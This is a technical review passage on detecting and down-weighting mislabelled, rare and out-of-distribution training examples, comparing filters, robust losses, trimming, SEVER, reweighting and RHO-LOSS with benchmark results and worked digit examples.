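*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024), a survey and benchmark, argues that scores should do more than separate mislabelled examples from correct ones, because examples of under-represented patterns are sometimes the most important. Forouzesh and Thiran built a filter with that aim in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023). They observed that the embeddings of hard but correctly labelled images move closer together during training, while those of mislabelled images may not, because mislabelled images look unlike the rest of the class they are labelled as.

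When training accuracy reaches 50%, their filter measures how far each image's embedding is from the average for its recorded class. It combines this distance with the share of epochs in which the network predicted the recorded label. A statistical model then divides the images into three clusters (easy, hard and mislabelled), and the filter removes the mislabelled cluster.

To test it, Forouzesh and Thiran made some classes of TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, harder than others. In separate experiments, they gave these classes fewer images, gave them more varied images, or altered images to bring them closer to another class. About 20% of the labels were wrong. The table compares their filter with one that clusters images only by total loss over training.

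| What made images hard | Filter | Images removed | Wrong labels removed | Hard images kept | Test accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classes | Total loss | 17% | 52% | 12% | 30.3% |
| Small classes | Distance and accuracy | 17% | 46% | 61% | 34.9% |
| Varied classes | Total loss | 21% | 63% | 69% | 45.6% |
| Varied classes | Distance and accuracy | 22% | 43% | 68% | 45.4% |
| Close to another class | Total loss | 30% | 97% | 70% | 50.7% |
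| Close to another class | Distance and accuracy | 16% | 68% | 77% | 49.8% |

In the first two experiments, both filters removed nearly the same number of images, which avoids the unequal comparisons that Chen and colleagues warn about. Forouzesh and Thiran's filter kept five times as many hard images when the images were hard because their classes were small. (It may have removed fewer wrong labels than the table shows, since its precision in that test implies that it removed about 38% of them.) With varied classes, the simpler filter was better at removing wrong labels and no worse at keeping hard images, so Forouzesh and Thiran's filter is most useful where a class has few examples. But even the smallest classes had about 25 images, and a lone image has no others of its kind to move towards.

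On CIFAR-10N, which contains real annotators' errors, training after filtering reached 89.9% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for the next best method. On Animal-10N, which also has natural label errors, the lead was only 0.05 points, less than the spread between runs. These accuracies don't measure how many valid rare images the filter kept.

It is also unclear whether hard, valid images form their own cluster. Chen and colleagues added a fourth cluster to their cleaner for these images, but the clean images that the cleaner wrongly removed were spread across a region that overlapped both the retained and corrupted images.

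*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) divides the training set into clean examples, mislabelled examples from the target distribution and OOD examples. It keeps the labels of the clean examples and softens those of the mislabelled ones towards a few plausible classes. OOD images may have no correct label, so it trains the network to recognise which classes they don't belong to. A method like this could make good use of the cat, but it has no category for a lone curled 7. If it classed the curled 7 as OOD, the network could learn that the image isn't a 7.

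### Review by people and models

A reviewer can use knowledge of the target that the training set lacks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes a handwritten 5 so odd that a classifier misclassified it as a 0 and a detector flagged it as OOD. The method retrieved the closest 0s and the closest images from other classes. The retrieved 5s resembled the input and the 0s did not, so a person could see that it was a valid 5. An input of an unfamiliar kind would resemble none of the retrieved images. The 5 was a test input, but a reviewer could check lone training images in the same way, and would probably recognise the curled 7 as a digit but not the cat. The example is only a case study, with no error rate for such judgements.

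Language models can help separate these examples, mostly by checking labels. *AutoVDC* (2025), for example, uses models that take both images and text to find wrong annotations in image datasets. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) has three language models label each text, rather than judge its existing label, and takes a majority vote. Where the vote disagrees with the recorded label, people check a sample of 500 and mark each recorded label as correct, wrong or ambiguous. If more than half are correct, the rejected examples go back into consideration. This protects valid examples that are hard for the models, though up to half of the restored examples could have faulty labels.

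*ASTERISM* (2026), which tests whether models look at all the images in a question, checks its own items with a stricter procedure. An auditor who reports a label error must be able to name the correct answer. A person makes the final decision if two auditors disagree, or if either one reports a defect or has low confidence that an item is valid. Requiring a correct answer works well for an ordinary 7 labelled 1, but the cat has no correct digit, so a review of training data would need a separate verdict for inputs that don't belong.

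When a model's prediction differs from an example's label, the example is worth inspecting, but the mismatch alone doesn't justify deleting it. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found that wrong reference labels and flawed test procedures caused much of these models' apparent error. Accuracy also changed with the number and order of images shown at once, so the result of using a model to check a label may depend on the other images in the batch.

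Human review isn't always independent of the models either. Annotators for *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of 328,000 photographs of data-centre hardware, saw the class a model had suggested, which could have influenced their answers. The new data raised accuracy from 31% to 64% on a test set labelled by people, but rejecting images from outside the 24 classes and recognising the rarest classes remain unsolved.

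Reviewers discard fewer valid examples if they look only at the doubtful cases. Suppose the post office's reviewers recognise 95% of strays but also reject 5% of valid digits. If they review all 50,250 images, they remove about 238 of the 250 strays and 2,500 valid digits. If they review only the 618 lone images, they remove the same 238 strays but only about 18 valid digits, and the share of OOD images among the remaining lone images falls from 40% to about 3%.

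## How do down-weighting and trimming work, and what do they assume?

If the post office can't review its doubtful images by hand, it can still limit their influence on training. Down-weighting replaces the average loss with a weighted one,

Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

where every weight wᵢ is zero or more. An example with a weight of 0.1 has a tenth of its usual pull on the parameters, and one with a weight of 0 might as well not be in the set. When the source of each example is on record, the size of the shift determines the best weight. Otherwise a method has to set the weight from something it can measure, which amounts to an assumption about what bad examples look like.

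| Method | Weight | Assumption about bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| Huber's loss | min(1, k / size of the residual) | They have large residuals |
| Generalised cross-entropy | p^q, where p is the probability of the recorded label | They contradict the model's predictions |
| Trimming | 1 for the lowest losses, 0 for the rest | They have the highest losses |
| Spectral filtering | 0 for gradients that reach far in one dominant direction, otherwise 1 | They push the parameters the same way |
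| Learned weights | higher if training on the example lowers the loss on a clean set | They conflict with clean examples |
| Importance weighting | target density / training density | They lie where the target density is relatively low |

### Robust losses

Huber's loss gives a point full weight if the size of its residual r is at most a cut-off k, and a weight of k/|r| otherwise. This limits the point's influence on the fit, which is its weight times the size of its residual, to k. A common choice for k is 1.345 times the standard deviation of ordinary residuals. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 have a mean of 6, but if that standard deviation is 1, Huber's estimate of their centre is 3. The 20 then has a residual of 17 and a weight of 0.08. The 1 is also down-weighted, to 0.67.

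This limits the influence a point gets from its residual, but not the influence it gets from its distance from the centre. The point (20,0) pulls the line down and has the smallest residual on that line, so it keeps its full weight, while the weight of the genuine point (4,4) falls to 0.76.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a similar approach for classifiers. Their loss is

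(1 − p^q) / q

where q is between 0 and 1. It approaches ordinary cross-entropy as q approaches 0, and equals 1 − p when q is 1. An example's gradient is p^q times its gradient under cross-entropy. With q = 0.7, that factor is 0.93 for an example whose recorded label has a probability of 0.9, 0.20 at a probability of 0.1 and 0.04 at 0.01. The half-trained network in the earlier example gave the recorded labels of the curled 7, the mislabelled 7 and the cat a probability of 0.1 each, so all three would get the same factor of 0.20.

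There is a guarantee for wrong labels that are uniformly random. With c classes and q = 1, an input's losses for all possible labels always add up to c − 1. If a share η of the labels is wrong, the expected loss on an input is

[1 − ηc/(c − 1)] × (1 − p) + η

where p is now the probability of the true label. For ten classes and η = 0.4, that is 0.56(1 − p) + 0.4, so a model that minimises the expected loss on noisy labels also minimises it on clean ones. With q = 0.7 this is only approximately true. By Zhang and Sabuncu's bound, the clean loss is then at most 0.11 above its minimum, on a scale that runs to 1.43. The guarantee concerns expected loss, however, and a network that memorises a fixed set of wrong labels can bring any of these losses close to zero on its training set.

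They also tested a truncated version, which trains on all examples for an initial period and then gives no weight to any example whose label has a probability of 0.5 or less.

| Wrong labels | Cross-entropy | q = 1 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.7, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 81.9% | 67.0% | 87.1% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% in five classes changed to a similar class | 80.1% | 45.5% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
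| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 48.2% | 9.0% | 61.8% | 62.6% |

The loss with the strongest guarantee, q = 1, had by far the lowest accuracy. It doesn't emphasise examples that the network hasn't learned yet, so training is slow. Even on clean CIFAR-100 labels, its accuracy peaked at 38.3% over 2,000 epochs, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% in seven epochs. In the second row, q = 0.7 did worse than cross-entropy, probably because the network can become confident in a wrong label that names a similar class.

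In another test by Zhang and Sabuncu, 40% of the training examples were OOD images from CIFAR-100 with random CIFAR-10 labels. Accuracy at the end of training was 62.9% with cross-entropy, 71.1% with q = 0.7 and 79.6% with truncation. With 40% wrong labels instead of OOD images, the figures were 62.4%, 64.8% and 79.1%. They attribute the weak results for q = 0.7 to measuring accuracy long after the network had started to overfit. Truncation seems to have largely prevented the memorisation that a low weight only delayed, because it sets the weight to zero.

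### Trimming and small-loss selection

Trimming keeps a fixed fraction α of the N training examples and drops the rest. The trimmed-loss objective is to find the parameters and the subset of αN examples that together give the lowest total loss. Finding the best subset is computationally hard even for linear regression, so Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, approximate it in rounds. They train on all the examples, keep the αN with the lowest losses, retrain on those, and repeat.

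They prove that this works for linear regression when only the outputs are corrupted. If the clean share is high enough, α is below that share and the inputs are well spread, each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, up to an error caused by ordinary noise. That error doesn't disappear even with unlimited data. There is no such guarantee for neural networks.

In Shen and Sanghavi's experiments on CIFAR-10 with 30% of labels systematically wrong, trimming raised accuracy from 73.5% to 87.1%, compared with 90.7% for training on the clean examples alone. They set α, the fraction of examples kept, to five percentage points below the true clean share, which a user wouldn't normally know. Trimming more than that can lower accuracy. On a small subset of MNIST with 10% of labels randomly wrong, accuracy was 92.5% without trimming, 92.4% with α five points below the clean share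 and 90.3% with α fifteen points below.

Trimming also removed OOD images when there were many of them. Shen and Sanghavi trained an image generator on a mixture of 70% MNIST digits and 30% clothing images, and trimmed by the loss of the discriminator, the network trained to tell real images from generated ones. After five rounds, 97% of the images they kept were digits. With 20% clothing images, the share of digits fell from 80% to 77% after the first round but reached 100% by the fifth. Both mixtures contained many clothing images, so the experiment doesn't show whether trimming would remove a single OOD image.

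*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks and trims within each batch. Each network picks the examples on which it has the lowest losses and passes them to the other to train on. A network that selected its own examples could keep reinforcing its mistakes, whereas two networks with different starting points tend to make different mistakes. Over the first ten epochs, the share of examples dropped rises from zero to the noise rate, which Han and colleagues assume is known.

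On CIFAR-10 with half of the labels randomly wrong, co-teaching reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 48.9% for ordinary training and 71.1% for a similar method with one network. With 20% of the labels wrong, ordinary training reached 76.3% and co-teaching 82.3%. Han and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee for the method. The best share of each batch to drop isn't necessarily the noise rate. On MNIST with 45% of labels changed to one particular other class, dropping 45% of each batch gave 87.6% accuracy, dropping 56% gave 97.9% and dropping 68% gave 69.5%.

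### When rare and OOD examples tie

Suppose the post office has 50,000 images, of which 2% are OOD and 4% are rare but valid, and all of these tie for the highest loss. Trimming 5% of the data would then remove five sixths of each kind on average, or about 833 OOD images and 1,667 valid ones. Trimming only 2%, the true share of OOD images, would remove a third of each kind, leaving two thirds of the OOD images in the data and still removing about 667 valid ones.

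More rounds may not correct this. Once a network trains on an example, its loss on that example tends to fall, while an example it no longer trains on keeps a high loss unless it resembles others that the network still trains on. The OOD and rare images kept in the first round are therefore likely to be kept in later rounds. A smooth down-weighting function has the same problem, since examples with equal losses get equal weights.

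Overall accuracy may not reveal the harm done by trimming clean examples. Shen and Sanghavi also used trimming against a backdoor attack, in which someone adds watermarked images with a chosen label so that the network learns to link the two. About 250 of some 50,000 training images were watermarked, and trimming dropped 2% of the set, or about 1,000 images, so at least 750 of those dropped were clean. In one case, the share of watermarked test images that the network gave the attacker's label fell from 97.5% to 0.1%, while ordinary test accuracy stayed at 90.3%. If many of the 750 clean images were rare, losing them would hardly change ordinary accuracy.

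### Why networks must be judged early

Trimming by loss works only while the network still has higher losses on bad examples than on good ones. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise. Once a network has memorised the entire training set, its losses are all near zero, so ranking the examples by loss is close to meaningless. Shen and Sanghavi's defence against the backdoor worked poorly unless they stopped the early rounds of training before the network could fit the watermarked images.

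Judging examples too early is also a mistake, because the network hasn't yet learned the correct labels. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) reports that selection gets worse when the initial period of training on all examples is either too short or too long.

There may be no good point in training to judge the curled 7, because the network probably has to memorise it, as it does the mislabelled 7 and the cat.

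### Masking and spectral filtering

Masking occurs when bad examples influence a model so much that it fits them closely and they look normal. Suppose Shen and Sanghavi's procedure had to keep four of five points, where four lie exactly on a line and the fifth is (20,0). It would drop (4,4), which is on the line, in the first round and in every later one. Searching all subsets of four would instead drop (20,0), because a line fits the other four points exactly.

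Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, look for the combined effect of bad examples instead of their individual losses. To shift a model substantially, a small group of examples needs large gradients that point in a similar direction. SEVER works as follows:

1. Train a model on the current data.
2. Compute each example's gradient gᵢ and subtract the average gradient ḡ.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred gradients vary most, known as the top singular vector.
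4. Score each example by ((gᵢ − ḡ)·v)², remove the highest scorers, and repeat.

The earlier example in 10,000 dimensions shows why this can work. Points centred 5 units away from the rest were almost the same distance from the mean as ordinary points. But if they make up 5% of the data, the variance in the direction of their shift is about 2.2, compared with 1 in every other direction. With enough data, an algorithm can find that direction, and the two groups are about five standard deviations apart along it.

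SEVER's guarantee holds for outliers of any form, as long as the good examples' gradients don't vary too much in any direction. If that variance is at most σ² and outliers make up a share ε of the data, SEVER has at least a 90% chance of finding parameters at which the true average gradient is no larger than a constant times σ√ε, plus the optimiser's error. Unlike the bounds for most simple methods, this one doesn't grow with the number of parameters.

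Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on spam filtering with outliers designed to fool detectors. With 1% outliers, SEVER's worst error was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other methods and 3% without outliers. In a drug-design task with 10% outliers, its squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the others and 1.23 on clean data. In the regression tests, most of the simpler filters did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly deleted good points.

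SEVER is also vulnerable to masking. With 3% outliers in the spam data, two rounds of filtering left a large error in 6 of 48 attacks. The model initially classified some of the outliers correctly, so their gradients were zero and SEVER couldn't detect them until it had removed others. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% in all six.

A rare valid group can have the same signature as an attack. For example, SEVER could remove the CIFAR-10 birds photographed against blue skies, because their gradients are large and share a direction. SEVER can also miss a single outlier, because one gradient among 50,000 that is ten standard deviations long adds only 0.002 to the variance in its direction, far too little to determine v. SEVER is therefore better suited to finding coordinated groups than to separating a cat from a curled 7. In the drug-design tests, it removed about twice as many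 points as there were outliers, so at least about half of the removed points were genuine.

### Weights learned from a clean set

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, point out that loss-based weighting methods contradict each other. Methods for wrong labels favour examples with low losses, while methods for imbalanced classes often favour those with high losses. They argue that choosing between these approaches requires a small, clean, unbiased set of examples.

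Their method asks whether a small training step on an example would lower the loss on the clean set. To a first approximation, the answer depends on the dot product of two gradients, so before scaling, the weight is

wᵢ = max(0, gᵢ · g_clean)

where g_clean is the average gradient on the clean examples. The method recalculates the weights for every batch, which makes training take about three times as long. Under certain smoothness conditions, Ren and colleagues prove that it converges to a point where the gradient of the clean set's loss is zero. That is only as useful as the clean set is representative.

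The post office's digits show which examples this method can and can't separate. In the last layer, the dot product of two examples' gradients equals the dot product of their error vectors times the dot product of their activations. Suppose the network gives a clean, ordinary 7 a probability of 0.8 of being a 7, 0.1 of being a 1 and 0.1 of being a 9. The dot product of this image's error vector and that of the 7 labelled 1 is −0.24. The two images' activations should be similar, which makes the dot product of their gradients negative too, so the mislabelled image gets a weight of zero.

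But the network predicts that the curled 7 is probably a 2, so its activations may resemble those of a 2. Against a clean 2 with probabilities of 0.8 for 2, 0.1 for 7 and 0.1 for 1, the dot product of the error vectors is again −0.24, so the curled 7 could also get a weight of zero. If the clean set contained another curled 7 with the same predictions, their dot product would be 1.46, which would favour keeping the example. But a clean set of 1,000 digits probably wouldn't contain one.

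Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped uniformly at random to other classes and 1,000 clean images. It reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for ordinary training and 78.7% when they fine-tuned the ordinary network on the clean images. But giving examples random weights, without using any clean images, reached 86.1%, so most of the gain is not evidence that the method identified wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, the method beat random weights by a larger margin, 61.3% to 58.0%.

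In a harder test, 40% of labels were changed to one "background" class, and ten clean images per class were available. The method reached 86.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.5% for random example weights. A much simpler approach, stopping ordinary training early and fine-tuning on the same clean images, reached 85.2%.

*Meta-Weight-Net* (2019) instead learns a function from loss to weight. As *CMW-Net* (2022) describes it, a small network takes an example's training loss and outputs its weight, and training adjusts this network to lower the loss on clean, class-balanced data. The network can learn whether to favour high or low losses, so the user doesn't have to choose in advance. But the curled 7 and the mislabelled 7 both have a loss of 2.30, so any function it learns gives them the same weight. *CMW-Net* also makes the weight depend on the class, which could help rare classes but not necessarily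 rare examples of common classes.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting gives an example at x the weight p(x)/f(x), where p is the density of the target distribution and f is the density of the training distribution. For example, if curled digits make up 1% of the target but 0.2% of the training set, each curled digit gets a weight of 5. For any fixed model, the expected weighted loss on the training data equals the expected loss on the target, provided that the weights are exact, the training data cover every part of the target, and the labelling rule is the same in both distributions.

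In Huber's mixture of a target and a contaminating source, this weight is the probability that the example came from the target, divided by the target's share of the data. It would be 0 for a cat if the target never produces cats, and positive for a curled 7. But calculating it requires the same information as identifying the example's origin. If the post office knows only that 250 of its 618 lone images are OOD, the best it can do is give each one a weight of about 0.6.

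Even correct weights may have little effect on a large network. Byrd and Lipton, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), gave the classes relative weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but for most ratios the results eventually became indistinguishable from unweighted training. A smaller study, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached a similar conclusion in experiments that included imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10.

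*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theoretical explanation based on margins. Once a network classifies an example correctly with a large margin m between the logits, its cross-entropy loss is roughly e^(−m). Multiplying that loss by 256 is equivalent to reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. That reduction matters when margins are around 5, but much less when they have grown to 100. A network that can fit every example can keep increasing its margins, so the weights gradually stop affecting where it draws the boundary between classes.

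This may also explain why Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation restored some of the weights' effect, since penalising large parameters keeps margins from growing without limit. Dropout, another common form of regularisation, didn't restore it. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that batch normalisation also partly restored the effect, to an extent that depended on settings unrelated to the weights. Giving a mislabelled image a weight of 0.01 may therefore only delay memorisation, whereas a weight of exactly zero removes its label from the training loss.

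### Accuracy on rare groups

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compared ten methods on seven medical image datasets and reported accuracy for individual classes. The table compares co-teaching with ordinary training when wrong labels are more likely on some images than on others.

| Images | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Co-teaching's effect by class |
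|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, nearly balanced classes | 20% | 86.0% | 90.5% | Better in every class |
| Tissue, very unequal classes | 20% | 82.5% | 87.6% | Worse in small classes |
| Skin lesions, unequal classes | 20% | 80.0% | 73.1% | Worse in most classes, with none right in two |
| Skin lesions, unequal classes | 50% | 55.4% | 65.7% | Worse in most classes |

The tissue images allow the clearest comparison, because Ma and colleagues created the unequal version by removing images from the nearly balanced set. Co-teaching raised overall accuracy by about five points on both, but on the unequal set it lowered accuracy in small classes. In the last row, it did worse in most classes but still raised overall accuracy by ten points because it did better in the largest class.

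In the skin lesion dataset with 20% of labels wrong, the network had higher losses on correctly labelled images from two small classes than on most mislabelled images. Co-teaching soon discarded every correctly labelled image in those two classes. It assumes that mislabelled images have higher losses, but the opposite was usually true for these classes, so a better estimate of the noise rate wouldn't have helped.

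Real-world labels caused similar problems. On eye photographs labelled by community health workers, co-teaching reached 38.3% accuracy, compared with 46.4% for ordinary training, and failed completely on two of the five disease grades. A robust loss that adds a noise-tolerant term to cross-entropy reached 56.0%. Ma and colleagues raised the accuracy of another selection method, DISC, from 45.2% to 57.2%. They made three changes together, including a separate threshold for each class, so the thresholds may not account for the whole gain.

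Other comparisons use groups within classes, such as the few waterbirds on land backgrounds in the Waterbirds dataset. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) measures accuracy on the worst-performing group as the share of wrong labels rises. Loss-based methods were less stable than one that corrects labels by comparing neighbouring examples, and the paper's own method, which aligns each class with reference data, did better than both. But the neighbour-based method could become unreliable when wrong labels were concentrated in the rare groups.

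*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) comes closest to treating rare and mislabelled examples differently. Its method learns weights from a carefully labelled set that also records each example's group. It gave most correctly labelled examples from rare groups higher weights than other examples, and gave almost all mislabelled examples from those groups weights near zero. Accuracy on the worst group fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the rest of the data were wrong. However, the method requires knowing in advance which groups are rare and having labelled examples of them, and the post office may not know that curled 7s exist.

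## Does giving priority to hard examples help?

Training more on hard examples can save a lot of time when most of the data are easy. Once a network classifies ordinary 7s correctly, it learns almost nothing from another thousand of them, but it can still learn from the digits it gets wrong. However, mislabelled digits and images that don't belong in the dataset also tend to have high losses, so a method that selects high-loss examples will select them too.

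### Training on the highest losses

The simplest way to give priority to hard examples is online batch selection. At each step, the computer draws a large batch at random, calculates the loss on each example, and trains only on those with the highest losses. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues tested this in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (2022) by training on a tenth of each large batch. When they randomly changed 10% of the labels, high-loss selection picked far more mislabelled images than random selection did. A large batch of 320 would contain about 32 mislabelled images, enough to fill the whole training batch.

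The table gives final accuracy for four ways of choosing examples. The last two use a model trained on held-out data.

| Training set | Random | Highest loss | Lowest held-out loss | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 60% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% label noise | 85% | 28% | 62% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 42% | 43% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% label noise | 50% | 4% | 43% | 60% |
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 65% | 48% | 72% |

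Selecting high-loss examples worked better than random selection on CIFAR-10 with clean labels, but much worse when some labels were wrong. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than random selection even with clean labels.

Focal loss gives priority to hard examples without leaving any out. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for detectors that check about 100,000 locations in an image, nearly all of them background. The loss is

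−(1 − p)^γ log p

where p is the probability of the correct label and γ is usually 2. Suppose a detector gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 at each of 1,000 background locations, and 0.1 at the one location with an object. Under cross-entropy, the object contributes only 2% of the total loss. Under focal loss, it contributes 64%.

The paper points out that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss. In the half-trained digit network, setting γ to 2 would multiply the cross-entropy gradients of the curled 7, the mislabelled 7 and the cat by 1.22, and that of a digit whose label the network gives a probability of 0.9 by 0.03. Generalised cross-entropy would instead shrink the first three gradients most. Focal loss therefore suits data with reliable labels and a very large number of easy examples.

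### Subtracting the irreducible loss

Mindermann and colleagues' own method, RHO-LOSS (reducible holdout loss selection), aims to pick the examples that would most improve predictions on held-out data. Let D be the data the model has trained on so far, and H a held-out set from the same source. The best next example (x, y) is the one that would make the labels in H most probable after training. Training on every candidate to find out would take far too long, but Bayes' rule gives a shortcut:

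p(labels in H | D and (x, y)) / p(labels in H | D) = p(y | x, D and H) / p(y | x, D)

This assumes that an input without its label reveals nothing about other examples' labels. The left side is how much training on the example would help to predict the held-out labels, and the right side is how much training on the held-out set would help to predict the example's label. If the held-out set would raise the probability of the example's label from 0.1 to 0.5, training on the example would make the held-out labels five times as probable. Taking logarithms turns the right side into a difference between two losses:

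loss of a model trained on D − loss of a model trained on D and H

Calculating this exactly is impractical for neural networks, so Mindermann and colleagues make three approximations. They use ordinary gradient descent instead of Bayesian inference, train the second model on H alone so that its losses need calculating only once, and make that model smaller than the main one. The second loss is then the irreducible loss, and the score is

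current loss − irreducible loss

A test on handwritten digits compared the approximated score with the most exact version that could be computed. The rank correlation between them was about 0.75 after the first approximation and 0.51 after all three.

Some invented losses for the post office's digits show how the score works.

| Example | Current loss | Irreducible loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
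| Already learned: an ordinary 7 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Noisy: an ordinary 7 labelled 1 | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Learnable: a hurried 9 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Rare but valid: the curled 7 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

High-loss selection would choose the mislabelled 7 and the curled 7 first. RHO-LOSS chooses the hurried 9, because the held-out set contains enough similar digits to make its label predictable. The mislabelled 7 has a negative score because the held-out model gives its label an even lower probability than the current model does.

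RHO-LOSS gives the curled 7 little priority because the held-out set probably contains nothing like it. The cat labelled 7 would probably have a high irreducible loss for the same reason, and could also score 0.2. RHO-LOSS therefore avoids many out-of-distribution examples like the cat, but it can't distinguish them from valid one-off digits like the curled 7.

This policy is reasonable for average accuracy, since all the post office's lone digits together could add at most 0.74 percentage points. The curled 7 also ranks above the ordinary 7 that the network has already learned, so the policy may select it when few learnable digits are left, though it may also have selected the cat by then.

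### Results of RHO-LOSS

The best evidence for RHO-LOSS comes from Clothing-1M, whose labels contain many natural errors. Averaged over five network designs, RHO-LOSS matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 18 times fewer steps, and its final accuracy was 2 percentage points higher. The held-out model had trained on only a tenth of the data and was only 62% accurate, but even a weak model can assign low probability to most wrong labels.

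The saving in computation was smaller, because scoring ten examples for every one used takes over three times as much computation as the training step itself. Including the computation for the held-out model, RHO-LOSS used 2.7 times less than ordinary training to reach the same accuracy. Scoring in parallel on spare machines could make the saving in time larger.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Mindermann and colleagues held out half of the training set. Random and high-loss selection couldn't use that half, which may account for part of RHO-LOSS's lead. But RHO-LOSS gave similar speedups in a version with no extra data, where each half of the training set supplies the irreducible losses for the other.

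The benefit didn't carry over to a test on language. *No Train No Gain* (2023) trained BERT on web text for a fixed computing time, including the time spent selecting examples. After 24 hours, the validation loss was 2.16 with RHO-LOSS, 2.18 with a method that favours high-loss examples, and 2.10 with random batches. In a 12-hour experiment that didn't count selection time, RHO-LOSS had a slightly lower validation loss than random batches (2.19 against 2.21) but a lower average score on later language tasks (77.2 against 77.8). The gain on Clothing-1M may therefore depend on that dataset's many wrong labels and repetitive images.

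RHO-LOSS can also neglect rare classes. Mindermann and colleagues kept all the images in 20 of CIFAR-100's classes but only 6% of those in the other 80. High-loss selection picked more images from the 80 reduced classes than random selection did, while RHO-LOSS picked somewhat fewer. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that RHO-LOSS could help or hurt minority groups, since the model learns common groups sooner but rare ones contribute less to the held-out loss. They suggest using a held-out set that represents every group well. *REDUCR* (2023) gives extra priority to classes the model does badly on. On Clothing-1M, it raised accuracy on the worst class by about 15% compared with the best earlier selection methods.

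### Optimising for the worst-off

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is meant to protect rare groups without requiring labels for which examples belong to them. It minimises the highest average loss on any distribution within a set distance of the training distribution, rather than the average loss on the training distribution itself. One version, CVaR (conditional value at risk), minimises the average loss on the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. If every group makes up at least α of the data, no group can have a higher average loss than this average.

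This focus on the worst cases greatly increases the influence of outliers. The post office's 250 strays make up 0.5% of its 50,250 images. With α = 1%, training concentrates on the 502 images with the highest losses, and the strays make up about half of the objective if all of them are in that group.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested DRO on COMPAS, a set of criminal records for predicting who will reoffend. Two versions of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy jumped from one epoch to the next. The researchers then removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. DRO became stable and accurate on the remaining data. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, DRO got much worse again, while ordinary training got only slightly worse.

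Zhai and colleagues call the 1,000 removed examples outliers, but they chose them by loss alone. These examples made up a fifth of the dataset and probably included many valid hard cases. The experiment with flipped labels is better evidence because the researchers knew which labels were wrong.

Their remedy, DORO, combines trimming with DRO. In each batch, it drops the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses, then minimises the average loss on the highest-loss fraction α of the rest. With a batch of 1,000, ε = 0.5% and α = 20%, it discards the five hardest examples and trains on the next 199. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group, with α and ε tuned for each dataset. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and CivilComments contains online comments that may be toxic.

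| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

DORO helped on all three datasets, though the gain on COMPAS was small. It works best if the worst outliers have higher losses than the rare group, because otherwise it discards examples from the group it is meant to protect. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group was highest when DORO discarded the 0.5% of examples with the highest losses (ε = 0.5%), and it fell with larger values of ε. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of that dataset, so even the best setting could discard over half of it if its members had the highest losses.

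Tuning also brings back the need for group labels. Zhai and colleagues chose the settings and the final model using a validation set with known groups. None of the ways they tried to choose a model without those labels was satisfactory.

The theoretical guarantee is weak for such small groups. Zhai and colleagues prove an upper limit on the worst group's loss. But if ε is more than about a ninth of the smallest group's share, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a tighter upper limit that holds for any model, however it was trained. For their limit to be useful on CelebA, ε would have to be below 0.09%. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) notes that DORO's algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

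### Outliers in active learning

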